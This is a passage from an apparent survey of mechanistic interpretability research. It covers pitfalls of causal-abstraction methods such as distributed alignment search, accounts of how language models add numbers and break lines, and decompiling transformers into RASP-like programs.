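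To find a real case, Makelov and colleagues studied GPT-2 Small on the indirect object identification task. Each sentence mentions two people, such as Mary and John, and breaks off after words like "John gave a bottle of milk to", where the right answer is "Mary". Earlier work had shown that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and that later heads use this signal to find the other name. DAS found one direction for the signal inside the layer-8 MLP and another in the residual stream after that layer. Makelov and colleagues then patched between sentences that differed only in the order of the names.

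| What they patched | Reduction in the preference for the right name | Preferences reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| DAS direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without the part the output matrix ignores | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without the part the later heads ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |

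The MLP results are suspicious because patching one direction had a large effect, while patching the whole activation, which includes that direction, had none. Removing the component that the MLP's output matrix maps to zero also eliminated most of the effect. The residual-stream direction passed both checks.

Similarly, for 40 pairs of facts in GPT-2 XL, patching a single direction changed which fact the model recalled, but patching the whole MLP activation made almost no difference.

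Makelov and colleagues expect this problem wherever an unused MLP lies between two components that communicate through the residual stream. The MLP receives the signal, so its activations vary with it. Because the MLP is wider than the stream, its output matrix can usually produce any direction in the stream, including the one that the later component reads. DAS can then combine an MLP direction that varies with the signal with another that affects the later component. Makelov and colleagues therefore recommend searching in the residual stream, where no skip connection goes around the patch, and also checking a direction's role by other means.

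Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to calling this an illusion. (Atticus Geiger is an author of both papers.) They argue that a good direction can have a component that the next matrix ignores, because natural activations vary in such directions too. They are right, and the direction (3, 4) in the two-neuron example has such a component.

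Their worked example is less convincing. They take the third unit of the copying network, which everyone agrees is the right one, and remove the component that the output weights ignore. Patching along the rest gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the check appears to reject a good direction. But removing the component shortens the vector to about 0.45, and they don't rescale it to length one, as is normal when patching along a direction. With the vector rescaled, the patch gives 5 again. It also gives 5 for the misleading direction, because the output is a single number, so we can't use this network to tell whether the check works.

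Wu and colleagues also regard a 4.2% reversal rate as finding nothing, because GPT-2 performs the task with 91.6% accuracy and their own studies routinely reach much higher scores. This criticism of the MLP result on names is fair, but it doesn't explain the factual recall results, where the patches did change the answers.

Much of the disagreement is about purpose. Someone who wants to control a model may not care which pathway a patch works through. But the pathway matters for a claim about the model's algorithm, because a patch can work by activating a dormant pathway that contributes nothing when the model runs normally.

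### Activations outside the natural range

Every natural activation in the copying network has the form (x, 0, x), so the patched activation (3, 2, 1) could never occur without the patch. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, show that patching often produces activations that don't occur naturally. For example, if the natural activations fill a disc of radius r around the origin, combining the first coordinate of (r, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, r) gives (r, r), which lies outside the disc. They prove that enough swaps of individual coordinates will produce a point outside any shape except a box aligned with the axes.

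They also measured how far activations depart from natural ones under three widely used methods. One adds the average difference between two classes of activations. Another rebuilds activations from features learned by a sparse autoencoder, and the third is Boundless DAS, which also learns how many dimensions to swap. All three methods produced activations that were further from the natural ones than natural activations were from one another.

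This is often harmless. Swapping only the third unit of the copying network gives (1, 0, 5), which is also unnatural, but nothing reads the first unit, so the mismatch has no effect. Grant and colleagues describe a more worrying case, in which four activation values feed three units:

- u₁ = ReLU(0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)
- u₂ = ReLU(h₂ − 0.5)
- u₃ = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The network answers A if the three units sum to more than zero, and B otherwise. The natural activations for A are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and those for B are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). Unit u₃ is zero in all four.

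The average difference between the classes is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to the first B activation gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), and the network answers A, as intended. But u₁ and u₂ are both zero, and the answer comes entirely from u₃, which no natural input activates. So we can't learn from this result how the network normally recognizes A.

Such a patch can also change the network's behavior in ways the experiment doesn't detect. Grant and colleagues extend the example with a context value and a third possible answer, C. The patched network answers A when the context value is below 0.75 and C when it is above that, although a natural activation would never lead to C with a context value below 1. An experiment that used only context values below 0.75 would miss the switch to C.

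To fix this, they propose adding a penalty when training the alignment map. For each swap, they average natural activations in which the algorithm's variables have the values the patch is meant to produce. The penalty grows with the patched activation's distance from this average. With Boundless DAS on a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty brought the patched activations closer to natural ones without lowering accuracy. In a synthetic task with ten classes, maps trained with only the penalty worked better on unfamiliar classes than maps trained on the network's answers.

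Grant and colleagues acknowledge that the remedy reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. One reason is that an average of natural activations can itself be unnatural. In their example, the average of the two A activations is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), which sets all three units to zero, so the network would answer B. They also recommend reporting how far patched activations depart from natural ones and repeating interventions in different contexts.

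### Alignment maps that do the work themselves

DAS usually restricts the alignment map to rotations, but the definition of causal abstraction does not require this. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without such a restriction, any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that meets five assumptions:

1. The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text.
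2. Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
3. At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
4. The network has enough neurons and layers to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in every layer.
5. The network solves the task.

The theorem concerns swaps whose values come from actual inputs, which is the usual practice. Its assumptions are all plausible. Sutter and colleagues show that the second assumption almost surely holds for transformers with random weights, if one ignores rounding. They argue that the third generally holds in practice, though it can fail in theory.

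The proof works because a sufficiently flexible map can act as a lookup table. By the second assumption, the activation for (1, 2, 3) identifies the input, so the map can put a 3 in the coordinate for s and everything else in the spare coordinates. Replacing the 3 with a 9 creates a combination that may not occur for any real input. The inverse map can send this combination to an activation that makes the network answer 12, which exists by the third assumption. The network therefore passes the test even though the map did the addition.

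Sutter and colleagues then tested whether such maps can be learned. They trained reversible neural networks as alignment maps for Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters, using the task of finding the indirect object. The candidate algorithm had one intermediate variable, which recorded the order of the names. At the middle layer, the learned maps reached 100% interchange-intervention accuracy on randomly initialized models of every size. The theorem doesn't cover these models, because it assumes that the network solves the task and they can't.

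A flexible map can also hide differences between layers. On the hierarchical equality task, linear maps were much less accurate in the third layer of a small trained network than in earlier layers, which suggests that the comparisons are no longer easily accessible there. With more flexible maps, accuracy was close to perfect in every layer.

Sutter and colleagues call the resulting problem the non-linear representation dilemma. Researchers who use only linear maps may miss variables that a network encodes nonlinearly, but with unrestricted maps they will find any variable they look for. Interpretability researchers had already faced a similar problem with flexible probes.

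Two of their results suggest that these interventions may still be informative. As the largest Pythia model was trained, simpler and simpler maps became sufficient, and a linear map scored close to perfect only in the fully trained model. The flexible maps that had scored 100% also failed when the test sentences contained names that were not in the maps' training data.

Restricting the map to linear functions does not fully solve the problem either. Suppose an averaging head adds a, b and c in a single step. The residual stream at the last position then contains both the total T and c, the token at that position. A linear map can define a coordinate T − c, which equals a + b. Swapping that coordinate from (4, 5, 6) into (1, 2, 3) while keeping c fixed changes T to 9 + 3 = 12. The same swap works for every pair of inputs, even though the network never added a and b first. If the network stores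 T and c in perpendicular directions, a general linear map allows this swap but a rotation does not.

*Parasite Features* (2026) reports that this happens in practice. Some linear maps combined causally unrelated features into an imitation of the variable the researcher was looking for. In a grammatical task, for example, the subject's gender could appear to control whether the verb was singular or plural. Pure rotations were also unreliable, because they failed to recover meaningful variables in tasks that needed more flexible maps.

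### Several explanations that pass the same test

Even without a flexible map, a network may match several algorithms. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for all the explanations of a network small enough to search exhaustively. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. Many combinations of simpler logic gates compute XOR, including "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A".

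They searched in two directions, following the field's two main strategies. In one search, they removed neurons and connections in every possible combination and found 85 circuits that still computed XOR perfectly on their own. For each circuit, they then listed every way of treating its neurons as logic gates that was consistent with the activations. They found an average of 535.8 ways per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

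In the other search, they started from two candidate algorithms and looked for groups of neurons that could represent the algorithms' intermediate values. They found 159 different mappings with perfect interchange-intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

The numbers are large partly because a single neuron can be interpreted in several ways. If its value is 0, 1 or 2 depending on how many of its two inputs are on, a threshold between 0 and 1 makes it an OR gate, and a threshold between 1 and 2 makes it an AND gate.

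When Méloux and colleagues increased the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one mapping. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but adding gates beyond about four did not reduce it further.

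The counts somewhat overstate the problem. Méloux and colleagues treat two explanations as incompatible even if they describe the same algorithm in different neurons, so the 45,543 explanations represent fewer than 45,543 algorithms. XOR also has only four distinct inputs, apart from the small amount of noise they added, so there are few cases in which a wrong explanation could fail. Still, two algorithms with different intermediate values passed the same test perfectly on the same network. A larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones also had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone, so the problem extends beyond logic gates.

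Several explanations were equally simple in these experiments, so simplicity alone couldn't determine which to choose. Méloux and colleagues also doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject a completely different algorithm. They suggest testing explanations against several independent criteria, or accepting that more than one may be useful. Further measurements can sometimes distinguish between the explanations, as they did for many of the Clock and Pizza networks.

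### The older problem of what counts as running a program

The philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle raised this problem in 1988 and 1992. They argued that if running a program only requires a mapping from physical states to the program's states, then almost any object runs almost any program. A rock, for example, passes through a long series of slightly different physical states, so we can label the first with the program's first state, the second with its second, and so on.

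David Chalmers replied in 1996 that a system implements a program only if it has separate parts whose causal relations match the program's, including in situations that never occur. The rock fails this test because the labels don't predict what would have happened if one of its states had been different.

Interchange interventions impose much the same requirement on a neural network. Sutter and colleagues prove that meeting this requirement isn't enough if the mapping is unrestricted, and Geiger and colleagues describe this theorem as an even stronger triviality argument.

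They respond by separating implementation from explanation. They define implementation relative to a set of permitted maps and accept that if every map is permitted, a network implements every algorithm the theorem covers. But a true claim of this sort may explain very little. We usually see only a small sample of a system's behaviour and want to know what it will do next, so a good explanation has to apply to new cases.

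They illustrate this with a child who can do the hierarchical equality task with shapes and faces. If the child does it by comparing each pair and then comparing the results, the child should also be able to do it with arrows pointing up or down. If not, the algorithm poorly describes what the child learned. By the same standard, an alignment map that works only for familiar names does not explain how a language model identifies the indirect object.

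Geiger and colleagues also stress that the maps in the theorem are hard to learn, and write that Sutter and colleagues could not learn them even with reversible networks. That is true of only one tested algorithm, which copies the first object and then computes the answer in one step. Its accuracy stayed around 50%. Flexible maps were quite learnable for the algorithms that compare the pairs and for the one that records the order of the names.

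Generalization is a good standard, but it doesn't rule out every misleading match. The map that finds a + b by subtracting c from the total would work on new numbers, even though it recovers the intermediate value from a result the network has already computed. To detect this, researchers have to check when the intermediate value appears as well as whether swapping it works.

### Restrictions that make a match informative

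A match is evidence for an algorithm only if the test could have failed. Each restriction below makes a wrong explanation more likely to fail, but also depends on an assumption about the network.

| Restriction | What it helps exclude | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Swap whole neurons or groups of neurons | Variables that exist only after the map combines neurons | Each variable has its own neurons |
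| Use only rotations | Maps that act as lookup tables | The network encodes each variable linearly, in directions that a rotation can separate |
| Swap in the residual stream, not inside an MLP | Dormant pathways through unused components | The relevant information passes through the chosen position |
| Keep patched activations close to natural ones | Units that only unnatural activations switch on | The natural sample is broad enough to show what is normal |
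| Find each intermediate before the layer that uses it | Values that the map works out backwards from the answer | Separate steps take place in separate layers |
| Test on values that the map has not seen | Maps that memorize examples | The network itself generalizes to those values |

The assumptions can be wrong, so a poor score is also hard to interpret. A network that encodes a variable along a curve would fail the test that uses rotations even if it ran the algorithm. Sutter and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the map case by case, and using linear maps where there is independent reason to expect linear encoding.

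Comparing the network with others requires less knowledge of how it encodes its variables. If the same search also succeeds on an untrained network, using the same kind of map and the same amount of training data, the score provides little evidence about what training produced. Searching the trained network for rival algorithms shows whether the test can distinguish between them. For the Pythia models, a flexible map would fail the comparison with an untrained network. A linear map would do much better, but its accuracy was sometimes higher than the model's own, which suggests that even a linear map can learn part of the task.

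The test on new values also needs a control, because either the map or the network could cause a low score. Running the network on the new inputs without a patch helps to separate the two causes. If the network still answers correctly but the swaps no longer work, either the map fitted only the training examples or the network handles the new inputs differently.

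## Arithmetic and counting in pretrained language models

Most of the networks discussed so far learned a single task that researchers designed. A language model learns to add as a small part of predicting ordinary text, and nothing in its training favours one tidy method. Researchers have described how language models add as a trigonometric algorithm, a collection of narrow rules, or a pair of parallel pathways. All three accounts concern answers that the model produces in one pass through its layers, without writing out any steps.

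### Numbers on a helix

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) studied three open models on all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J answered 80.5% of them correctly, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama-3.1-8B 98.0%. Each model has a single token for every number involved.

They first recorded GPT-J's activations for individual numbers after the first layer. For 0 to 99, the first principal component rose almost in a straight line. A Fourier transform over the numbers 0 to 360 also showed strong waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10. They combined the line and the waves into a "generalized helix", which describes a number a by nine values:

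a, together with cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

A fitted matrix converts these nine values into an activation. The Fourier evidence for the helix was fragile, since the wave with period 2 disappeared when the analysis covered 361 numbers instead of 360. The period of 100 was also chosen partly because our number system is decimal. The case for the helix therefore depends on interventions.

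In the main experiment, they ran the model on a sum whose first number was not a, then replaced the activation at that number's position with the fitted helix for a. They measured how much this raised the logit of the correct answer to the sum with a as its first number. The table gives the largest effect at any layer of GPT-J, and compares the helix with the true activation, its first nine principal components and a ninth-degree polynomial in a.

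| Task | True activation | Helix | Principal components | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.77 | 2.98 |

On addition, the helix had 86% of the true activation's effect. An overly flexible fit doesn't seem to explain this, because a helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no causal effect, and one fitted to 80% of the numbers also worked on the other 20%. Removing the helix's directions from the activation did about as much damage as removing the whole activation. On the last three tasks, the helix did worse than the principal components, so the activations probably contain other information about numbers that those tasks use.

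Kantamneni and Tegmark then traced how GPT-J combines the two numbers. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy both helices to the last position. MLPs in layers 14 to 18 turn them into a helix for a + b, and later MLPs convert that helix into scores for the possible answers. GPT-J still answered 80% of the prompts when all but about 1% of the neurons were fixed at their average values. Replacing the inputs to the remaining neurons with fitted waves in a, b and a + b preserved roughly 75% of the performance.

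Kantamneni and Tegmark identify the models' addition procedure as the Clock algorithm from modular addition, but their evidence doesn't establish this. A helix for a + b shows how the model represents the sum, not how it computes it. The Pizza algorithm, for example, also starts from circles and ends with waves in a + b. The Clock's distinguishing step is multiplying waves in a by waves in b. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the models do this but couldn't isolate the step.

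The account also fits Llama-3.1-8B, the best of the three models, less well than the other two. The helix for a + b had a weaker effect on Llama's answers than on theirs. Kantamneni and Tegmark think Llama probably uses modified algorithms, perhaps because its MLPs are gated, meaning they multiply two different transformations of their input.

A plausible reason for a model to use circles is that neighbouring numbers are close together on a straight line, so small errors in position matter a great deal. A straight line fitted GPT-J's number representations with an R² of 0.997, but adding along that line gave the right answer to fewer than 20% of the sums below 100, while GPT-J itself got over 80% right.

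### A bag of heuristics

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) reached a different conclusion about some of the same models. They studied addition, subtraction, multiplication and division in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two Llama 3 models, mainly the one with 8 billion parameters.

Activation patching on prompts that the model answered correctly pointed to a circuit of a few attention heads and most of the MLPs. With everything outside the circuit fixed at its average value, the circuit had a faithfulness of 0.96 on additional prompts that the model answered correctly. This score compares the logit of the right answer with the highest logit, so it is a proxy for accuracy.

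They then took the 200 most important neurons in each of 16 layers and plotted each one's activation for every pair of numbers. Many of the plots showed a simple pattern. One neuron in layer 24 was active on subtraction problems with answers between 150 and 180, and it raised the scores of numbers in that range. Others were active when the first number was even or fell within some range. On 226 − 68, several such neurons each raise the score of 158 a little, and together they make it the top answer.

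Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics", as opposed to a robust algorithm or memorization of individual problems. They drew up a list of rule types by inspecting the plots, then matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one type. A neuron counted as a match if the prompts that most strongly activated it had more than 60% overlap with the prompts covered by the rule.

They tested the account by switching off all the neurons assigned to one type of rule. Accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on prompts the rule covered, and by less on other prompts. Switching off neurons from several rules relevant to the same prompt lowered accuracy much more than switching off the same number of irrelevant ones. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage of training they examined.

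The account explains mistakes less well. If the model fails because too few rules apply, the problems it gets wrong should have fewer relevant neurons, but on average they had more. The neurons' total support for the right answer was only slightly lower on those problems. Part of the process must also happen in sequence, although the word "bag" suggests that order doesn't matter. The neurons that respond to just one of the two numbers often pass information to later layers without directly raising the score of any answer.

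### Two pathways in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They trained a second network to imitate the model's MLPs using 30 million "features", units that are each active on only a few inputs and often have a recognizable meaning. They then traced which features influenced which others on a given prompt. The features don't reproduce the model exactly, so an error term covers the difference.

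Researchers found that a language model computes 36 + 59 through two parallel pathways. One estimates the size of the sum, with features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 leading to a feature for a sum near 92. The other finds the final digit, with a "lookup table" feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 leading to a feature for a sum ending in 5. Together they give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. This method doesn't need a carrying step, because the approximate sum already includes whatever a person would carry. When the researchers prompted the model to explain its answer, it produced a description of the schoolbook method, including carrying the 1. A model's explanation of its own arithmetic is therefore poor evidence about its algorithm.

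The same lookup feature was active in astronomical tables, financial tables and academic citations. In one citation, the model had to give the publication year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the journal's founding was 1959, so volume 36 came out in 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature for 6 and 9 with the one for 9 and 9, the model's answer changed to 1998. This is good evidence that the feature computes a final digit in many contexts and doesn't just store answers to problems written as "a + b =".

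Lindsey and colleagues present case studies and do not estimate how much of the model's addition the pathways explain. Their method gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published examples from these successes. They say that even these examples capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

### Where the addition accounts agree and conflict

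The helix and heuristics accounts both come from studies of GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, so differences between models can't explain their disagreement. The accounts also share much of the same circuit. In both, a few attention heads move the numbers to the last position, and a small share of the MLP neurons in the middle and late layers do most of the computation.

Kantamneni and Tegmark disagree with Nikankin and colleagues about what those neurons do, but both descriptions can be true of the same neuron. Kantamneni and Tegmark modelled the neurons' inputs, whereas Nikankin and colleagues classified neurons by their outputs. Suppose a neuron's input is cos(2π(s − 5)/10), where s is the sum, and the neuron is active only when this input is above 0.5. The input is 1 when s ends in 5, about 0.81 when s ends in 4 or 6, and at most 0.31 otherwise. Fitting the input would reveal a wave with period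 10, and plotting the output would show that the neuron is active only when the sum ends in 4, 5 or 6.

The pathways in Claude are consistent with a helical representation of numbers. The helix's circles with periods 2, 5 and 10 carry information about a number's final digit, while its straight part and its circle with period 100 carry information about the number's size.

A network that adds with waves could also need the lookup features, even though they may look like memorized facts. The input to a neuron in a plain MLP is a weighted sum, so if the two numbers contribute to it separately, their contributions add. The inputs for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 then have the same total as the inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. If the neuron is active whenever its input is positive, and it is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it must also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, so it can't detect "the sum is 5" in one step.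 It can respond to a particular combination of inputs, such as a 6 with a 9, and a later layer can merge these combinations.

The most striking pattern in the models' mistakes doesn't show which account is correct. When GPT-J gave a wrong number, it was exactly 10 too low 45.7% of the time and exactly 10 too high 27.9% of the time. Kantamneni and Tegmark tested whether the model was failing to carry, but answers 10 too low were no more common when the final digits added up to 10 or more. They attribute the errors to the last stage, where the model reads the answer from the helix. Numbers that differ by 10 occupy the same points on the circles with periods 2, 5 and 10, so the model can easily confuse them. But rules about final digits combined with slightly wrong rules about ranges would produce the same mistakes, and so would Claude's two pathways if the approximate sum were off.

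Researchers still disagree about whether the neurons' patterns come from one shared structure or from many separately learned rules. One test would be to remove the period-10 waves and check on which numbers the model fails. If the model relies on one shared structure, its accuracy should drop by a similar amount across the whole range of numbers, whereas with separate rules it could drop in some ranges but not in others.

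### Months, weekdays and ordinary sums

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) strengthens the case for a shared structure with evidence from Llama-3.1-8B, the model that the helix account fitted least well. The paper examines how the model answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?" Language models represent the months as a circle, which word statistics alone can produce. The model might answer by moving around this circle, or it might add 6 and 8 to get 14 and then convert 14 to February.

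Distributed alignment search located both the month and the number of months to add at the last position, just before the MLP in layer 18. Either one could be swapped there with over 95% accuracy. Immediately after that MLP, the accuracy of swapping the month dropped by about 80 percentage points, while the accuracy of swapping the answer reached 100%. Weekdays, hours and ordinary addition showed much the same pattern. The circle of months became readable at the last position only in layers 22 to 25, after the model had combined the inputs.

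They then swapped activations between tasks. If the model answers questions about months by adding ordinary numbers, copying the relevant part of the activation from "6 + 8 =" into such a question should make it answer "February". The swap produced the predicted answer about as often as the model normally gets such questions right. The corresponding swaps for weekdays and hours worked at least 40% of the time.

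Swaps in the other direction, from the August question into an addition problem, produced 14, or sometimes 114, in over 60% of cases. Questions with sums of 3 and 15, which both lead to March, produced different numbers after the swap. A model that simply moved around a 12-month circle would have lost that difference. Even on questions that the model got wrong, such as "twenty months after October", the swap produced the correct sum in 63% of cases. In those cases, the model had added correctly but failed to convert the sum into a month.

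Earlier plots of the month circle lacked this kind of test, in which the two candidate algorithms predict different answers. The alignment search was also trained on each task separately, so it could not simply have learned to make swaps between tasks succeed.

Feucht and colleagues also trained probes on ordinary addition to read waves with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Changing the activations along the probes' directions also changed the answers to questions about months, weekdays and hours. The changes had to be ten times the normal size, which suggests that these waves alone may not fully determine the answer. The team found 28 neurons in the layer-18 MLP, about 0.2% of the total, that took part in all four tasks. These neurons formed separate clusters, each computing the sum for a different period.

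The model represents the months in a circle, which would suit modular addition, but it uses decimal addition instead. Similarly, *Convergent Evolution* (2026) finds wave-like number representations in many different language models, but shows that models with similar representations can differ fundamentally in their functional structure.

### Counting characters to break a line

Emails, source code and old printed documents often have lines of limited width. To predict where such a line ends, a language model needs the number of characters already in the line, the maximum number allowed, and the length of the next word. The tokens it receives don't include their lengths. Barez and colleagues mention studies from 2015 and 2016 that had already found neurons tracking line length in recurrent networks.

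*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026, an archival version of a 2025 paper) reconstructs how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines. The researchers gave the model prose wrapped at a fixed maximum width, between 15 and 150 characters. By the third line, it usually broke lines in the right places. In their main example, the limit is 50 characters, the current line has 42, and the next word is "aluminum". Adding a space and the word would bring the line to 51 characters, so the model should start a new line.

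A linear probe could read the number of characters so far from an early layer with an R² of 0.985, but the model does not store the count along a single direction. When Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150, the averages lay on a twisting curve, and six principal components captured 95% of their variance. Ten features covered the curve, each active over its own range of counts.

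Fitting 150 distinguishable counts onto a straight line would require either very large activations or very small gaps between neighbouring counts. A curve that bends through several dimensions can keep the counts apart at a similar distance from the origin.

Gurnee and colleagues show that ripples like the curve's arise whenever many points, each similar only to its neighbours, have to fit into a few dimensions, so the ripples alone are not evidence of an algorithm. The interventions are stronger evidence. Removing the directions that contain the curve substantially worsened the model's predictions only where the next token was a line break. In the aluminum example, replacing the average activation for 42 characters with the average for another count changed whether the model broke the line, and making the replacement in only the six dimensions was enough.

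### How attention compares two curves

The model also has a curve for the line width, which it stores at the line breaks. It has to compare the two curves to compute how much room is left. Gurnee and colleagues found attention heads that do this, which they call boundary heads.

A simplified version with circles shows how such a head works. Put a count of i characters at the angle θi on one circle, and a line width of k at the angle θk on another. Suppose the head's query and key matrices rotate one circle relative to the other by θd. The dot product of the two points is then

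cos(θ(k − i − d)),

which is largest when exactly d characters remain, whatever the line width. With one-dimensional representations, the dot product would be proportional to k times i, which has no peak at any particular distance from the end of the line.

A single circle is not enough. If θ is 2° and d is 5, the score is 1 with five characters left and still 0.995 with eight. If θ is 20°, the score with eight characters left drops to 0.5, but the pattern repeats every 18 characters. Using both angles gives a precise peak without the repetition, which is one reason for the curve to have more than two dimensions.

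The measurements match this description. Before the head's matrices are applied, the directions for count and width have a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. After they are applied, the direction for each width aligns almost perfectly with the direction for a slightly smaller count, so the head attends strongly to the previous line break as the current line fills up. A random head in the same layer shows almost no such alignment.

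One boundary head gives similar outputs when 5 and 17 characters remain, but other heads use different offsets, and adding the heads' outputs produces a curve that distinguishes counts across the whole range. Later in the network, the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word vary in nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate the cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't. On real text, a boundary fitted to average activations scored a position with a line break higher than one without 91% of the time.

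The model estimates the number of characters in the line by combining rough estimates from several attention heads, rather than by adding up token lengths one at a time. Five heads in the first layer provide an estimate with an R² of 0.93, and eleven heads in the first two layers raise the R² to 0.97. Each of these heads attends to the previous line break for the first few tokens, then spreads its attention over recent tokens. In effect, it estimates how many tokens the line contains, multiplies by an average length of about four characters, and corrects for unusually long or short tokens.

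Gurnee and colleagues also used the mechanism to predict a mistake the model would make. Some of the counting heads attend to "@@", which marks the start of a section in files that record code changes. Inserting "@@" into the aluminum example without changing the line's length diverted these heads and disrupted the prediction of a line break. Most of the 180 two-character sequences they tried had only a moderate effect, and those that diverted the heads more tended to disrupt the prediction more.

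Several parts of the process remain unexplained, including how the model combines the widths of several earlier lines and how it handles words of more than one token. Gurnee and colleagues first tried to work out the mechanism with probes and patching alone, but made little progress because they were looking for the wrong quantities. For example, they had not thought to distinguish the current position from the line width. They worked out which intermediate quantities to test from the features, which a separate network had learned without labels.

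### When a model combines several methods

For both addition and line breaking, the simplest description of the procedure has the best support. In addition, the model estimates the size of the sum, works out its final digit and combines the two. In line breaking, it estimates how much room is left on the line and compares that with the length of the next word. Each step involves many components with overlapping roles. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes the addition findings as "an interacting plurality", whereas the word "circuit" suggests a single self-contained mechanism.

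The helix's 86% and the heuristics account's 0.96 measure different things, so they can't be compared or added. The 86% is a share of the effect of replacing one activation, and the 0.96 is how well a set of components works on its own. Those components would score 0.96 whether their neurons implemented heuristics, a Clock or something else. Neither number is the share of sums that the model solves with the named method.

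Interventions are also harder to interpret when a model uses several methods in parallel. Removing one rule's neurons may do little damage because other rules still support the right answer, and a strong patch can override methods that normally contribute to that answer.

A claim that a language model has learned "an" algorithm for addition is reasonable only if it specifies the step and the inputs it covers. Similarly, in the study of hidden Markov models, no single candidate algorithm matched the language models in every setting. There is good evidence that Llama-3.1-8B uses one mechanism to add small numbers, months, weekdays and hours, but that evidence doesn't extend to long multiplication or to models that tokenize numbers differently.

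The way a model splits numbers into tokens may matter a great deal. The open models in these studies have one token for each small number, but Gemma-2-9B splits numbers into digits, so it needs a further procedure to combine them. *Convergent Evolution* reports that in models trained on addition from scratch, tokenization determines whether wave-like representations appear at all. When each number is a single token, several strategies work, and the representations vary with the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the weights during training.

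## Rebuilding the algorithm as a program, a prediction or a proof

Someone who knows a network's algorithm should be able to write it as a program that gives the same answers as the network, predict which inputs the network will get wrong, or prove how accurate the network is without trying every input. These tests are harder to pass by accident than a probe or a single patch, because the reconstructed algorithm usually has to cover the whole path from input to output.

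### Translating weights into a program

In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) rewrite a trained transformer as a program and then delete as much of the program as they can. They write the program in D-RASP, a language in the same family as RASP-L. This reverses the usual approach, in which researchers guess an algorithm and then look for it in the network.

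A D-RASP program starts with two variables, one recording the token at each position and one recording the position itself. It has four operations:

- *Select* scores how much each position should take from itself and each earlier position.
- *Aggregate* turns the scores into weights with softmax and computes a weighted average of a variable.
- *Element-wise operations* apply a function at each position separately, as an MLP does.
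- *Project* converts a variable into scores for the possible next tokens.

To see how the translation works, consider one attention head in the first layer. The residual stream at position i is Et(i) + Pp(i), where t(i) and p(i) are vectors that mark the token and the position with a single 1, and E and P are the embedding matrices. If M is the product of the head's query and key matrices, its score between positions i and s is

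(Et(i) + Pp(i))ᵀ M (Et(s) + Pp(s)).

Multiplying this out gives four terms: token with token, token with position, position with token, and position with position. Each term becomes one *select*. The matrix in the first term, EᵀME, has a row and a column for every token, so a person can read off how strongly an "a" attends to an earlier "b", whereas M acts on coordinates that have no meaning of their own. The translation continues layer by layer, and each path that information can take through the attention heads gets its own variable.

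Huang and colleagues prove that the program gives exactly the same outputs as the transformer if every layer normalization is linear. Ordinary layer normalization isn't linear, because it divides each vector by its own standard deviation. They therefore replace this division with fixed scaling factors, fitted to preserve the network's predictions, and continue only if the network's answers stay nearly the same.

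The full program is too long to read. With four heads per layer, the program for a one-layer transformer has 56 lines and the program for a four-layer transformer has 16,201,616, because the number of paths grows exponentially with depth. The researchers avoid writing it out by pruning in stages, starting with whole groups of lines. They put a gate on each connection and train the gates to remove as many connections as possible while keeping the predictions close to the original ones. They then try to replace the remaining matrices and MLPs with simple standard operations, such as "find the same token".

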